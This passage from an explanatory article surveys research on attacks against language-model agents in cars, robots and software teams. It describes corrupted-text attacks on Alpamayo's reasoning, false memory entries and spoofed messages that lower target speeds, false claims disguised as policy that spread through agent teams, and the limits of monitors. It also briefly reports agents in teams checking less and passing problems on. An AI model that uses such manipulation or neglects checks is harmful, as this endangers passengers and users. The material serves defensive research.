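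Success here means that the car was further from the reference path for a while than in a run with clean text, not that it crashed. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four additional collisions across the clips. Some of the deviation may be chance, because two clean runs can also drift apart. Comparing clean runs with each other would show how much of the 72 per cent the corrupted text explains.

On recorded scenes, the attack on Alpamayo 1's path succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, even with up to 100 attempts per scene. The two tests define success differently, but the gap fits the earlier finding that small errors can build up once a car acts on them.

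Changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path, which is the most important result for a consistency check. A corrupted explanation still read sensibly because its parts agreed well with one another, but it indicated little about where the car would go. For Alpamayo 1 on recorded scenes, successful attacks on the path raised the collision rate from about 10 to 16 per cent, while successful attacks on the overall reasoning left it slightly lower, at about 8 per cent.

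A check that compares the explanation with the path could therefore detect a mismatch when only the path changes. It would also raise false alarms when only the explanation goes wrong, and miss cases in which both change together. Monitoring the explanation alone is no easier. Teymoorianfard and colleagues could identify altered reasoning because they had a clean run of the same scene, which a car on the road does not have.

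Reasoning also takes time, and the delay grew in proportion to the length of the explanation. On recorded scenes, corrupted text at least doubled that length in 25 per cent of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 10 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. This is another form of the timing attack from the previous section, because a good path might arrive too late.

The researchers' defence is a short program that cleans the text before the model reads it, removing stray characters and matching misspelt words to a small vocabulary. This cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 84 to 43 per cent, with almost no delay. Attacks on the path also succeeded less often when instructions were shorter, in 15 per cent of cases with 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 53 per cent with 51. Neither measure would help against altered images or a well-spelt false instruction, although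 both models largely ignored malicious instructions written in clean text.

### Slow advice and a fast gate

Agents can also be layered above conventional driving software. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, often with a memory and access to outside tools. Eslami and Yu propose two agents for a car, neither of which can operate the brakes or steering. A personal agent interprets the passenger's requests and remembers their preferences, and a driving strategy agent turns these into proposals such as a target speed or a lane change.

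Every proposal goes through the fixed-rule module described in the previous section, which always gives the same answer to the same input. The module checks collision distances, acceleration, the shape of the road and traffic law. A separate monitoring agent may also assess whether a proposal makes sense given the scene and recent events. This assessment takes longer, so the monitor can advise the module but not overrule it. If the monitor is overloaded or doesn't respond, the car relies on the fixed rules or a cautious default.

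The gate limits the effects of a language model's errors, but Eslami and Yu's experiments show that large errors can still get through. In tests with the language model Llama 3.1, they added one false entry to the personal agent's memory, suggesting that the car should stay below about 45 kilometres an hour because of a minor internal problem. Across eight situations, target speeds fell from 80–90 kilometres an hour to 30–60. The gate would not block these speeds, because they are all physically safe.

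A false message from roadside equipment had a similar effect. It lowered one target speed from about 90 kilometres an hour to 36, and another, on a residential street, from 45 to 9. The experiments generated target speeds but did not drive a car. If a car did slow to 36, traffic behind it still travelling at 90 would approach at 15 metres per second and close a 60-metre gap in four seconds.

A minimum speed in the gate would reject some of these proposals, but it would also stop the car from slowing sensibly for fog or roadworks. A better test would compare the reported speed limit with the map, the signs the camera can read and the speed of nearby traffic. Eslami and Yu recommend consistency checks on meaning like this one. The car usually has time for them because adopting a new speed limit is less urgent than braking for a pedestrian.

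*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a gate that takes some account of meaning. A language model shielded from the user's instructions applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and expresses the results as precise logical constraints. A conventional algorithm then changes any plan that breaks them. In simulation and on a real robot, with attackers trying to obtain harmful behaviour, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from about 92 per cent to under 3 per cent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

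This is much stronger evidence than an untested design would provide. However, the attacks came through the instructions, and the constraints depend on the robot's information about its surroundings. If perception fails to report a person in a doorway, the language model has no basis for writing a constraint that protects them. RoboGuard therefore protects against a bad planner much better than against a compromise in an earlier layer, such as perception.

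### When one agent's output becomes another's premise

Developers also combine agents into teams that write software, analyse data or answer questions. One agent might draft a plan, a second write code from it and a third review the result. The agents pass text to one another, and each usually starts from what it receives. This structure resembles the chain from sensor to brakes in an autonomous vehicle.

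Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one error in teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. The error, added to the first agent's instructions, was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents whose work relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent's work did so in every run, and in the sixth, 89 per cent of agents' work did on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

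In teams with a central coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in another, because it could spread only if the coordinator repeated it.

The researchers describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the error in round *t*. Then:

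*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and β is the chance that it picks up the error from one colleague who has it. The product covers every colleague *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. For five agents who all read one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent's chance of picking up the error is therefore 37 per cent if one colleague has it and 1 − 0.63², or 60 per cent, if two do. Repetition thus acts like confirmation, even though all the copies come from one source.

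Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this model: an error will grow at first if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the network of messages feeds back on itself. It is 4 for the five agents above, so βρ is 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025.

The rule works badly for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. It predicts no growth there, but the error reached 92 per cent of agents in the researchers' five-agent chain. An error can cause harm without a loop if each agent passes it to the next. The fitted values also come from tests with a meaningless codeword, so they measure copying more than acceptance of a false claim.

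How an attacker presented a false claim mattered more than what it said. Inserted plainly into a conversation, a false claim rarely affected the final result. Disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix, the same kind of claim affected the result in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth.

### Containing an error in text

Xie and colleagues' defence sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. If a new claim contradicts the record, the defence blocks the message and returns it for correction. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the defence either looks for outside evidence or passes the claim on with a warning. The researchers compared this with agents that review their own work and with a guard that judges whole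 messages:

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Time per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 s |
| Claim tracking, fewest checks | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
| Claim tracking, most checks | 94% | 93% | 218 s |

The guard on whole messages usually kept the error out of the final result but seldom left anything usable, so containment alone is a poor measure. Claim tracking did far better on both counts. Part of its success may come from the evidence available, because the researchers built the knowledge base it used. Claims that no trusted source covers would be harder to settle.

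Detection alone made almost no difference. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the step that blocks and returns messages, only 3.1 per cent of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. The checks still used time and computing power.

*Hallucination Cascade* reports a more favourable pattern. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using three different language models, on ten subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims, with higher scores being worse. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

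Errors shrank in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiments but spread in Xie and colleagues' teams. The most likely reason is that the later agents in the first case could correct errors from their own training. A language model has read a great deal about photosynthesis, so it can correct a mistake about it. But it can't know whether a company has moved its data, so it has nothing to check a false notice against. The experiments also differ in that Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over errors that arose naturally, while Xie and colleagues followed one error chosen to be plausible.

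As the error score improved, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, over the same three agents. Later agents may have lost some correct details when they removed or softened doubtful claims. The error score can therefore fall without the final answer becoming more accurate.

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied software and consulting tasks in which teams acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

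When a team relies on the coordinator to correct errors, the coordinator's mistakes can reach the whole team, just as its corrections can. Tsai and colleagues noted the same risk for the cross-layer coordinator in a vehicle.

### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

Teams of agents and layers of driving software share several weaknesses. Five agents that read the same false document are like five aircraft systems that use the same false satellite position. A reviewer that runs on the same language model as the writer may make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's identical inertial units did. A planner that accepts a detector's output without checking it is much like an agent that builds on an earlier agent's summary. In each case, adding parts gives little protection unless they provide independent evidence.

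Checks on a language model's statements cannot measure error the way checks on a car can. A car's speed, steering and position obey physical laws, so a model of the car can predict the next measurement, and the residual is the difference between the prediction and the measurement. A program can compare a sentence such as "the data source has moved" with other sentences and label it supported, contradicted or neither, but it has no expected value to subtract and no sensor noise from which to set a threshold. A cumulative sum of small disagreements would therefore have little meaning.

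Some software tasks provide checks that don't depend on another language model's opinion. An agent's code can fail its tests, a total can differ from the sum of its parts, and a downloaded file can have the wrong fingerprint. Where such checks are available, they are a better defence than another round of review.

Software teams also have more time, and they can undo some of their mistakes, for example by restoring the old version of a program after a faulty change. Waiting usually does little harm, so a check that adds a minute to a task may be acceptable. A car at 30 mph travels 800 metres in that minute, and it can't undo a collision. But software teams lose their advantage when an agent sends a payment, publishes private data or deletes the only copy of a file. The slow checks belong before those steps, just as a car needs to complete its checks before entering a junction.

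A vehicle with a language-model planner may act on claims that have no residual, and it has little time to verify them while driving, so it is important to separate decisions by urgency. The car can usually keep to its old route while it verifies a reported road closure, but the part that brakes for an obstacle can't wait for a language model to finish.
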